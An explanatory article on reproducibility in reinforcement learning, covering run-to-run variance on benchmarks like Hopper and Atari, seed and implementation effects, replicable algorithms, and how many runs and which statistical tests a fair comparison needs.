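# Reproducibility and Reporting Standards in Reinforcement Learning, and Whether Benchmark Scores Match What Designers Intended

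## What does a reinforcement-learning paper report, and what would it mean to reproduce it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, to control robots and, more recently, to train the language models behind chatbots and software agents. The field is at least forty years old, but Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, traces its wider adoption to 2015, when the program DQN combined it with deep neural networks and learned to play Atari arcade games at superhuman levels.

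Reinforcement-learning researchers judge their methods mostly by experiment. A team trains a system on a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and publishes the score. A reader may doubt that another team would get the same score, or that the score, even if every team could reproduce it, shows that the system does what its designers wanted.

### The training loop

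Hopper is a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot, and it moves only in a vertical plane. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Hopper*, the goal is to hop forward by applying torque (turning force) at three joints.

The program that controls the robot is the agent, and the simulator is its environment. At every step, the agent receives a description of the situation and chooses an action. The simulator then computes what happens next and returns a number, the reward. For Hopper, the description is eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. The action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. The eleven numbers are an observation rather than the full state, because they leave out the robot's position along the track. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online tutorial on reinforcement learning, draws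 this distinction and adds that researchers often write "state" for both.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In current work it is usually a neural network. Often the network outputs probabilities, and the program uses them to draw an action at random.

Hopper's reward at each step has three parts:

reward = 1 if the robot is upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

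"Upright" means the torso is more than 0.7 metres off the ground and leans by less than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. The torque penalty can never exceed 0.003, so the robot earns about one point per step for staying up, plus its speed in metres per second. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so the longest episode covers eight seconds of simulated time. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second for all eight seconds covers 16 metres and has a return of about 3,000.

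No two episodes need be alike, since the simulator slightly disturbs the starting position and the policy may itself be random. Training therefore aims at a high return on average. Most algorithms also count later rewards for less, which gives the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over everything random in the process. OpenAI's reasons for discounting are that a reward now is intuitively worth more than one later, and that an endless sum of rewards may not be finite without a discount. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds in Hopper) counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

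In policy-gradient methods, which are common, the program tries out the current policy, estimates which small changes to the network would raise the expected return, makes those changes and repeats the process, often for millions of steps. A run is one complete training from scratch.

Papers usually report the average return without a discount, whereas most agents optimise the discounted return in the formula, as Castro points out. The two objectives can rank policies differently. Suppose one Hopper policy earns 4 points a step and falls after 200 steps, while another earns 3 points a step for all 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the first policy scores higher, at about 346 against 300. Without the discount, it scores far lower, at 800 against 3,000. Castro allows that the mismatch may be desirable as a kind of test, but asks researchers to state the discounts used in both training and evaluation.

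### What goes into a paper

A typical paper presents a new algorithm in mathematical form and compares it with baselines, the existing methods it should beat. In *Reproducible, Reusable, and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Pineau (2018) observed that most papers on policy gradients used the same few baselines, listing TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. The authors train each method several times on each task, then plot learning curves, which show how the return rises during training, and print a table of averages.

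*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers usually do three to ten training runs per task, and that five or fewer has become common since DQN. They do so few because training takes so much computing time. Five runs on each of some fifty Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Most papers then summarize the runs as a single mean or median, without indicating how much it might change if someone repeated the experiment. Researchers also need a reporting rule, a procedure that turns recorded episodes into the published score. Agarwal and colleagues describe averaging the scores from the final training episodes as typical and relatively safe, but some papers instead report the highest score reached during training.

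The literature on reproducibility relies mainly on two families of benchmarks. One is a set of simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks roughly in order of difficulty. They range from balancing a pole on a cart to controlling a three-dimensional humanoid, with Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant in between. Papers normally report the raw return for each robot.

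The other is the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, which connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console and offers around 60 games. The program receives screen images, chooses among at most 18 joystick and button combinations, and takes its reward from the game's points. The standard experiment lasts 200 million screen frames, or about 38 days of play at 60 frames a second (Castro writes "38 hours", which must be a slip). A shorter version, Atari 100k, tests how quickly a method learns by allowing it 100,000 decisions, or roughly two hours of play, on each of 26 games.

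OpenAI Gym, a software toolkit, gave such tasks a common interface. The paper *OpenAI Gym* (2016) also describes a website with scoreboards where users could post results. In *Gymnasium*, the paper on the toolkit's successor, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a lack of standardisation in environments and algorithms still holds research back. Tasks can also change while the interface stays the same. Hopper is now in its fifth version, which corrected an error that had awarded the point for staying upright even on steps where the robot was no longer upright. Under the default settings a fall ends the episode, so the error added one point per fall. But this was one of many changes, and the Farama Foundation warns that training results from versions 4 and 5 differ for most of the robots.

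Atari scores need one more step before anyone can average them, because one game counts in single points and another in thousands. The usual solution is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

On the normalised scale, a program that presses buttons at random scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. If random play earns 200 points in some game, the human earns 1,200 and the agent earns 1,700, the agent's normalised score is 1.5. Many papers report this as 150% of human performance.

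The "human" score in the formula comes from the test gamer whom the DQN team employed, as Castro notes, so it is less representative than Agarwal and colleagues' term "average human" suggests. In a game where that tester did only slightly better than chance, the denominator is small, and a modest lead in points becomes a very large normalised score. One such game can dominate the mean over a whole suite, which is why many researchers prefer the median.

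### Three senses of "reproducible"

Researchers disagree about what "reproducibility" means. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed more than a dozen definitions and found that they conflict. In one early usage, reproducing a result meant recalculating a figure from the original data, parameters and programs. Another author held nearly the opposite, writing that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results another team has obtained, swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a "reproduced" badge from 2019 means something different from one awarded in 2021. "Reproduced" now means that the other team used the original authors' materials, and "replicated" means that it built its own.

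Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, reviewed the same confusion across the sciences and proposed keeping the word "reproducibility" but dividing it into methods, results and inferential reproducibility. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, adapted the three terms to computing, and Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, still relies on their version.

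Methods reproducibility means that running the original code again gives the same result. Suppose a team trains a new algorithm once on Hopper and reports a return of 3,200, against 2,600 for the baseline (these numbers are invented). It publishes its code, its settings and its random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Those choices determine the network's initial parameters, the disturbance of the starting position and the element of chance in each action. A second laboratory runs the code with that seed and gets exactly 3,200. Getting an exact match takes care, even with the same code and seed. The Farama Foundation notes that MuJoCo's behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of arithmetic operations changes, and Agarwal and colleagues add that some graphics-processor computations vary even when the seed is fixed.

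Results reproducibility means that a new experiment gives statistically similar values. The second laboratory writes its own version of the algorithm from the paper's description and trains it ten times, with ten new seeds. The returns run from 900 to 3,300 and average 2,300, while ten new runs of the baseline average 2,500. To check that its own code isn't at fault, the laboratory repeats the runs with the original code and sees the same spread. Nobody misreported anything, but the figure of 3,200 came from a lucky run, which others could repeat because the seed was published. The result has methods reproducibility but not results reproducibility. Studies of real algorithms in 2017 and 2018 gave researchers good reason to fear this situation.

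Bouthillier and colleagues make the general point that a conclusion reached with a fixed seed may hold only for that seed. They retrained eight kinds of image-recognition network on a set of handwritten digits, and the ranking of the eight changed greatly from one trial to the next. The ranking was more stable on a different set of images, but a researcher who trains each network once cannot know which case applies. They also explain why a single lucky run is not enough for a paper. Someone who only wants a working Hopper can use the policy that scored 3,200, but a paper makes a claim about the algorithm, and each trained policy is only one sample of what the algorithm produces.

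Inferential reproducibility concerns a paper's conclusion rather than its numbers. Suppose the ten new runs had agreed with the paper, and the authors had concluded that their algorithm is better at learning to move. A third team then tries it on Walker2d and the humanoid, where it scores below the baseline. The Hopper figures are still correct, but the conclusion is too broad. Bouthillier and colleagues regard such failures as useful because they lead researchers to a narrower and more accurate claim, such as that the algorithm helps with simple bodies.

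The borders between these senses are not sharp. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, would say that trying to repeat a finding from the paper alone, without its code, tests the conclusion, whereas Bouthillier and colleagues class reimplementation under results. Gundersen would apply "reproduce" only to experiments and say that new evidence for a hypothesis corroborates it. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, a report on the NeurIPS conference's own programme, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021) define reproducibility as getting similar results from the same code and data. This definition is closest to the methods sense, and a paper can satisfy it even if it contains the lucky Hopper run.

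### The score and the intention

All of these definitions compare one experiment with another. Rerunning an experiment cannot tell us whether the score reflects what the designers wanted.

Hopper's stated goal is to hop forward, but its reward is based on staying upright and on speed, with no term for hopping. A robot that stands still for a full episode scores about 1,000 points, more than the roughly 900 for one that hops at 2 metres per second and falls after 300 steps. Now suppose an algorithm reliably produces a robot that shuffles along on its foot at 2 metres per second without leaving the ground. The original code, new seeds and an independent implementation all give a return of 3,000, and tests on other robots confirm that the algorithm gets a higher return than the baseline. The result is then reproducible in every sense, even though the robot doesn't meet the stated goal.

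How much that matters depends on what the task was for. An engineer who needs a machine that can clear obstacles has failed, but a researcher who wanted only to compare two learning algorithms may not mind. Even that researcher has a further aim, since Castro says of Atari that most such work is meant to produce a method that will be useful on real problems, not a superhuman video-game player. This is a question of validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. To judge it, someone has to know what the designers wanted and then look at what the robot actually does. Designers can write down what they wanted in a form of documentation called Reward Reports.

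## Why do runs of the same algorithm give different scores?

Pendulum-swingup is a simulated task in which a program has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and keep it there. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the algorithm PPO on it 100 times, changing only the random seed. About 30 of the runs failed, with scores near zero, and the others learned the task. If 30% is the true failure rate, about one in six teams that train PPO five times will see no failures, and another one in six will see three or more.

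The pendulum is an extreme case, but large differences between runs are common. Tanaka and Mahmood did 100 runs per task on dozens of simulated control tasks and measured the gap between a very good run (the 95th percentile) and a very bad one (the 5th) as a share of the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks that all the algorithms could at least partly learn, the gap averaged 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four algorithms they compared. In the same test on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples such as pictures with captions, the gap never exceeded 5%.

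### How a small difference grows

A reinforcement-learning agent's current policy determines what training data it collects, so two runs that start from different networks can learn from different data. Two runs of an image classifier may also start from different networks, but they both train on the same fixed collection of pictures.

A small chance difference early in training can make two runs of the same algorithm diverge, because it changes the policy, and the new policy changes the data the program learns from next. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a cascading effect. Suppose two copies of the same program start to train on Hopper, the one-legged robot. By chance, the first tips forward a few times and gets points for speed before it falls, while the second stays upright and gets its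 one point per step. The first now has data about moving forward, so its next policy moves forward more often and produces more such data. The second has learned mostly about standing, and may never try anything else for long enough to learn that hopping scores higher.

Nagarajan and colleagues also measured what sets the cascade off. They wrote a version of DQN in which they could switch each source of randomness on or off, and trained it for 20 million steps on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. There were five sources:

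- **Initial weights.** Training starts from a network filled with random numbers.
- **Exploration.** An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would rarely discover a better one. DQN therefore takes random actions, all the time at first and 10% of the time after a million frames.
- **Sampling from memory.** DQN stores its last million or so experiences and trains on small random batches of them.
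- **The environment.** Newer versions of the Atari benchmark repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has chosen.
- **Graphics-processor arithmetic.** The processor's rounding errors can differ slightly from one run to the next.

With all five sources of variation controlled, five runs produced identical learning curves. The team then let one source vary at a time and did five runs for each.

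| Source left to vary | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 0% |
| Sampling from memory | 133 | 7% |
| Graphics-processor arithmetic | 127 | 12% |
| Exploration | 127 | 17% |
| Environment | 29 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 109 | 44% |

Five runs are too few to rank the sources with confidence. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the spreads for initial weights and exploration. When they took each run's best score instead of its last, the figure for memory sampling rose from 7% to 21%, largely because of one unusually good run. The table does show that any one source is enough to make the runs' scores differ.

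Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, found little evidence that some initial weights are consistently better than others. On five tasks in which an agent controls a simulated robot from camera images, they trained pairs of runs that shared their initial weights and first experiences but differed in every other random choice. If some initial weights were better, the two runs in a pair would tend to do well or badly together, but the correlation between them was very small on all five tasks. This is compatible with the Breakout result, although the algorithms and tasks were different. Changing the initial weights alone can start a cascade, but other sources of randomness can still start one when the weights are shared.

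Bjorck and colleagues then trained the same agent with 40 seeds per task to find where runs went wrong. On a walking task, most of the spread in scores came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. Replacing some of a good policy's actions with random ones lowered its score only gradually, so the environment did not cause the spread. The agent's image processing did not cause it either, since runs that started with already trained image-processing layers varied about as much.

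The failed runs shared a numerical fault. The agent passes its raw output through the function tanh, which maps any number into the range the robot's joints accept, from −1 to 1. Around zero, tanh has a slope of 1, so a small change in the network changes the action. At a raw output of 5, the slope is below 0.0002. In the failed runs, the raw outputs had grown so large that every action sat near −1 or 1, and small changes to the network had almost no effect. Training relies on the effects of small changes, so it stalled. All the runs seem to have begun in this state, and most got out of it.

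Three changes, chiefly rescaling the signals inside the network to limit their growth, reduced the standard deviation on the walking task from 350 points to 6 and raised the average score from 769 to 964. With two more changes, the average standard deviation over 21 tasks fell to less than a third of its original value. Engineers can therefore reduce some of the variation, but the same fix doesn't work for every algorithm. Bjorck and colleagues tested only one agent. When Tanaka and Mahmood tried similar rescaling on two others, it narrowed the spread for PPO but mostly left SAC's unchanged.

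### Seeds, settings and code in 2017

In these experiments, the settings stayed fixed within each comparison. When researchers compare a new method with published baselines, the settings and code often differ too, and two studies from 2017 showed how much these differences affect scores.

In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) examined two popular baselines, TRPO and DDPG. TRPO limits how far each update may change the policy. DDPG trains a second network to predict future reward and adjusts the policy toward actions with higher predicted reward. The team ran both algorithms on Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves more stably than Hopper. After finding good settings, they trained TRPO ten times on each robot, changing only the seed, and randomly split each robot's ten runs into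 two groups of five.

On HalfCheetah, the two average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If a paper had labeled them as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was better. On Hopper, the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). A single split shows that chance can produce a convincing false difference between five-run averages, but not how often it does.

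*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) also reports the HalfCheetah comparison, with the same test statistic and p-value. Three people worked on both papers, and the matching numbers are best counted as one result. The later paper, presented at a conference in 2018, is better known and has a much broader design. It covers TRPO, DDPG, PPO (which, like TRPO, limits the size of updates) and ACKTR (which combines such a limit with a second network that makes predictions). Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time and trained each version five times for 2 million steps, always with the same five seeds. The score was the average return over the last 100 episodes.

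The size of the policy network had the largest effect. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The standard errors were 62 and 33, so the choice of seeds can't explain the gap. Henderson and colleagues found a likely reason. PPO is supposed to change the policy in small steps, but with the larger network each update changed the action probabilities about 34 times as much, on the measure they used. A lower learning rate or a tighter limit on policy changes might have helped. DDPG on HalfCheetah did better with the larger network, scoring 5,579 against 4,198 with the smaller one. A team that gives every algorithm the same network to make a comparison fair may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

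Scores also depended on which implementation of an algorithm was used. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network sizes. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, the version in the rllab software library scored 834, and OpenAI's Baselines version scored 205. The order was different on Hopper, where OpenAI's version scored 2,828, close to the original's 2,674, and rllab's scored 1,303. All three implemented the same published algorithm but differed in details. For example, rllab's version estimated future reward with a simple linear formula, while the others used a neural network. Researchers could have made a new algorithm look better against TRPO on HalfCheetah by choosing OpenAI's version as the baseline.

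Scores can also depend on reward scaling. Some researchers multiply every reward by a constant, often 0.1, before passing it to DDPG. A positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes the size of the numbers the predicting network has to output, and with it the size of the network's training updates. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG could fail to learn HalfCheetah with constants below 0.01, and that the effect of scaling depended on the robot and on whether the network normalised its internal signals. Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no scaling than with the 0.1 that earlier papers had recommended.

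The task also affects how much runs vary. With default settings, DDPG had the highest average of the four algorithms on HalfCheetah, at 5,037, and the lowest on Hopper, at 1,632. Its 95% confidence interval on Hopper was 607 to 2,370, much wider than TRPO's 2,854 to 3,076. Hopper falls easily, so one random exploratory action can end an attempt early and leave the agent with less to learn from. Henderson and colleagues observed that DDPG tended to learn only to survive until the time limit.

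### What a fixed seed can show

Fixing the seed appears to remove the variation that chance causes between runs. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training system built on the robot simulator Gazebo, demonstrates this with PPO on a hovering task. The learning curves of five runs with the same seed coincided, while those of five runs that differed only in seed spread widely.

The coinciding curves count as only one result for PPO, like the lucky Hopper run. Repeatability is still useful, because a programmer who edits one line and sees a different result knows that the edit caused it. Nagarajan and colleagues add that exact repetition helps even when the published result was a fluke. If a second team can recreate the fluke, it can investigate how it arose. Otherwise, the two teams may argue about whether one of them made a mistake.

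Tuning the random seed like any other setting, or reporting only the best runs, produces a higher score than a new user of the method should expect. The code Islam and colleagues were using included a routine that searches for the best seed. Henderson and colleagues found papers that reported only the best two, three or five of their runs.

Even with a fixed seed, two runs on a graphics processor can differ, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions can therefore change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units working at once and may combine their results in a different order each time. In the Breakout experiment, these tiny rounding errors took tens of thousands of steps to change the agent's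 choice of action. By the end of training, they had produced the 12% spread in the table.

Scores also vary between runs in supervised learning, where the model doesn't influence the data it trains on. When Morin and Willetts (2020) repeatedly trained image classifiers with fixed seeds in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, the standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was still about 74% of what it was with different seeds.

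Some software can force the processor to calculate in a fixed way, and Nagarajan and colleagues used this to get five identical runs. The same program produced a different learning curve on a second machine with a different graphics processor, operating system and library versions, although each machine repeated its own curve exactly.

### Algorithms that give the same answer by design

Theorists have taken a more ambitious approach, which is to design algorithms that return the same policy even when chance deals them different data. Their definition comes from work by Impagliazzo and colleagues in 2022. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

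$$\Pr\left[A(S_1; r) \neq A(S_2; r)\right] \leq \rho$$

Here S₁ and S₂ are two independent sets of data from the same source, and r is the string of random numbers the algorithm uses for its own choices. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, r includes the random initial policy, among other things, while the environment supplies fresh randomness in each run. Two laboratories would share a seed for the algorithm but not for the simulator, and with ρ = 0.1 they would have to get exactly the same policy at least 90% of the time. This is a much stronger requirement than getting the same policy when the simulator's randomness is fixed too.

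*Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave the first replicable algorithms for problems in which an agent moves between a limited number of states. With S states and A actions, the best method that explored for itself needed a number of samples that grew as S⁷A⁷. *From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about S²A/(ρ²ε²) for short episodes, where ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best one. Without the replicability requirement, the number grows only as S × A. For a problem with 1,000 states and ρ = 0.1, replicability therefore multiplies the data needed by roughly 1,000 for the extra factor of S and by another 100 for the factor of 1/ρ², ignoring constants. Hopkins and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the S² factor.

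These algorithms still need a shared seed, and a different seed may lead to a different policy. Without a shared seed, no algorithm can guarantee a single answer, even for simple problems. In *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a short list of possible answers. An algorithm is weakly k-list replicable if, for each environment, there is a fixed list of at most k policies and the algorithm returns one of them with probability at least 1 − δ. It is strongly k-list replicable if the list also covers the whole sequence of policies the algorithm tries during training, which could matter in settings such as clinical trials.

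The difficulty comes from actions that are almost equally good. Zhang and colleagues use a chain of eight steps, each with two actions that succeed 52% and 48% of the time. An ordinary algorithm estimates both rates from a few dozen trials and picks the action with the higher estimate. The worse action often looks better by chance, and eight such choices allow 2⁸ = 256 policies. In 500 runs, the ordinary algorithm produced 168 different policies.

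Their remedy is to accept slightly less reward. The algorithm goes through the actions in a fixed order and takes the first whose estimated value is within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 0.03, the 500 runs produced only 12 policies. Runs could still disagree about whether an action qualifies if its true shortfall from the best is almost equal to the tolerance. The algorithm therefore draws the tolerance at random, which makes it unlikely to land too close to any shortfall if the estimates are accurate enough. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, there are at most S × A × H shortfalls. These divide the possible tolerances into at most SAH + 1 intervals, and every tolerance within an interval gives the same policy.

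An agent that has to explore also needs to ignore states it can hardly ever reach, and the algorithm uses a second random threshold to choose which ones. The main theorem is that weak list replicability is possible with a list whose length grows as S²AH², and strong list replicability with one that grows as S³AH³. For ten states, two actions and ten steps, the weak list has at most about 20,000 policies, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can have a list much shorter than SAH/3 when the policy must be close to optimal and failures must be rare.

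The number of samples is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ. In ordinary learning, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, which about doubles when the failure rate is reduced from 1% to 0.01%. In the strongly replicable algorithm, the same reduction requires estimates 100 times as accurate, which takes around 10,000 times as many samples. The constants are also very large. For the ten-state problem, with ε and δ both 0.1, the published formula requires the agent to know how its actions move it between states to within about 3 parts in 10¹⁶, which would take on the order of 10³⁰ trials by ordinary sampling. Theorists choose such constants to make a proof work, and a practical version could use far fewer samples, but it would lose the guarantee.

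The theorem covers "tabular" problems, in which the algorithm can keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Hopper's eleven observations are continuous numbers, so its states can't be listed in a finite table, and an Atari screen has far too many possible images to list. A deep network handles such problems by estimating values for situations it has never seen, but those estimates aren't guaranteed to be as accurate as the proof requires. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* covers problems that a weighted sum of known features can describe, which is far simpler than a deep network. Zhang and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, but they did add their tolerance rule to DQN and similar programs. Larger tolerances made small control tasks more stable but lowered the scores. On one Atari game, the rule improved the score by more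 than 10%. The rule works only where the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, so it can't set Hopper's torques.

For deep networks, similar behaviour may be a more realistic goal than identical policies. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training policies both to earn a high return and to act alike across runs in the situations they encounter. Consistency can't be the only aim, because an algorithm that ignored its data and always produced the same useless policy would be perfectly consistent.

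## How many runs does a fair comparison need, and how should they be summarised?

The number of runs a team needs depends on how large an improvement it hopes to show, compared with the spread between runs. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real difference the power of an experiment. If two methods have the same spread, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

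Here δ is the true difference between the methods' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of one method. α is the risk of a false positive, which means reporting a difference between equally good methods, and β is the risk of missing a real difference. Researchers usually set α at 5% and β at 20%, which gives 80% power. The two z values, taken from the standard normal distribution, are then 1.96 and 0.84.

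The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 80% of experiments when the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose Hopper runs have a standard deviation of 500 points. To detect a true improvement of 500 points, a team needs 16 runs per method (2 × 2.80² ≈ 15.7, rounded up). To detect an improvement of 250 points, it needs 63, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs required. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to language models and calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 99 runs.

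Five runs per method, the common number in published work, give 80% power only for differences of at least about two standard deviations. A smaller improvement can still reach significance by luck, but the observed difference must be at least 1.24 standard deviations, even if the standard deviation is known exactly. If the true improvement is half a standard deviation, every significant result in its favour therefore overstates it by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

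### Finding out the spread

Researchers rarely know σ in advance, so they have to estimate it from a small pilot experiment. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant. They calculated that a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size with five runs of each variant, and a 19% chance with ten. (The two-sided formula above gives 12 runs.) When they repeated the experiment with ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

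Small pilots tend to underestimate the spread, sometimes badly. In another example from Colas and colleagues, a team that needed 17 runs would have settled on 7 because its five-run pilot underestimated the spread by an unlucky but not unusual amount. They advise at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. On a benchmark that needs a lot of compute, the pilot alone would use more compute than most published experiments.

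A comparison can need fewer runs if both methods use the same seeds and are compared seed by seed, because any random variation they share cancels out. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends this for simulators in which the same seed produces similar events under either method. In deep reinforcement learning, the correlation may be too weak to help. Agarwal and colleagues trained a single algorithm on Atari twice with the same 100 seeds, and even these two sets of scores were barely correlated.

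More runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the test itself. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory on small grid-world mazes. For a conclusion about the 64 test mazes alone, 21 seeds gave the target precision. A conclusion about mazes in general would need 178 seeds, and the paper recommends adding mazes instead.

### Which tests work with few runs?

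Colas and colleagues opened their 2018 tutorial with two learning curves for HalfCheetah, labelled Algo1 and Algo2, each averaged over five runs of the same DDPG code. Two statistical tests still found a significant difference between them, one with p = 0.031.

Henderson and colleagues had also found a difference between two halves of a set of ten TRPO runs. To measure how often this happens, Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. A test with α at 5% should find a false difference one time in twenty. With groups of five, Welch's t-test found one slightly more often than that, and the bootstrap found one about twice as often as it should.

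Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a threshold that is higher when there are few runs. The bootstrap treats the recorded runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. A program draws new samples from them, with repeats allowed, recalculates the difference each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If one run in twenty fails badly but none of five recorded runs did, no new sample will contain a failure, and the range will be too narrow.

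Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six statistical tests on simulated scores with bell-shaped, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and on 192 real runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah. They advised against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs, or a permutation test (which shuffles the labels of the two methods) with fewer than ten. Tests based on ranks, which textbooks often recommend for small or skewed samples, did badly when one method's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, and more runs then produced more false positives. Welch's test was the most robust, although its false-positive rate rose to about 10% with skewed scores. They therefore recommended Welch's test, with α set at 1% in case of doubt.

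The simulations agree with the formula, which gives 16 runs per method for 80% power when the true difference is one standard deviation. With bell-shaped scores, Welch's test detected a difference of that size in 27% of comparisons with five runs per method, 55% with ten and 86% with 20. The formula agrees less well with Colas and colleagues' result for the real runs, in which SAC beat TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations. They report that 10 to 15 runs were enough for 80% power, whereas the formula gives 19, which is the safer number to use.

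Most papers make many comparisons at once. Testing a new method against four baselines on six robots gives 24 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, about one comparison would still come out significant on average at a significance threshold (α) of 0.05. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of comparisons. With α lowered to 0.05/24, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 31 runs per method instead of 16.

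### Summarising many games at once

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with a harder case, in which researchers have a few runs on each of many tasks and want one overall result. For their case study, they trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game in Atari 100k, the short benchmark of 26 games. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs of DER, the study used 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of processor time.

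From these runs they drew random sets of 3, 5, 10 or 20, treating each set as if it were a separate paper. The median score varied so much between sets that published medians could not settle which algorithm was better. DER, for instance, may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked them the other way round. Folk wisdom held that 20 or 30 runs would be enough, but comparing algorithms by median score took 50 to 100.

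The median was also biased. Researchers average the runs on each game and then take the median of the 26 averages. When those averages are noisy, the result differs from the true median, even when averaged over many repeats of the experiment. SPR's expected median shifted by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average lead over the DrQ variant.

Some published gains came from how scores were chosen for reporting. CURL reported the highest score from ten evaluations during training, while the scores of earlier methods came from the end of training. The highest of ten noisy measurements is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, even if the policy never changes. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, in the same way as CURL, it scored far above CURL's published result. SUNRISE reported the best of eight settings for each game,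 using three runs of each setting. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER eight values of a dummy setting that had no effect, picked the best in the same way, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage.

Their first recommendation is to publish every overall score with an interval computed by a stratified bootstrap. If there are five runs on each of 26 games, a program draws five scores at random from each game's five recorded scores, with repeats allowed. It computes the overall score from the 130 draws, repeats the procedure thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. "Stratified" means that the program draws from each game's scores separately.

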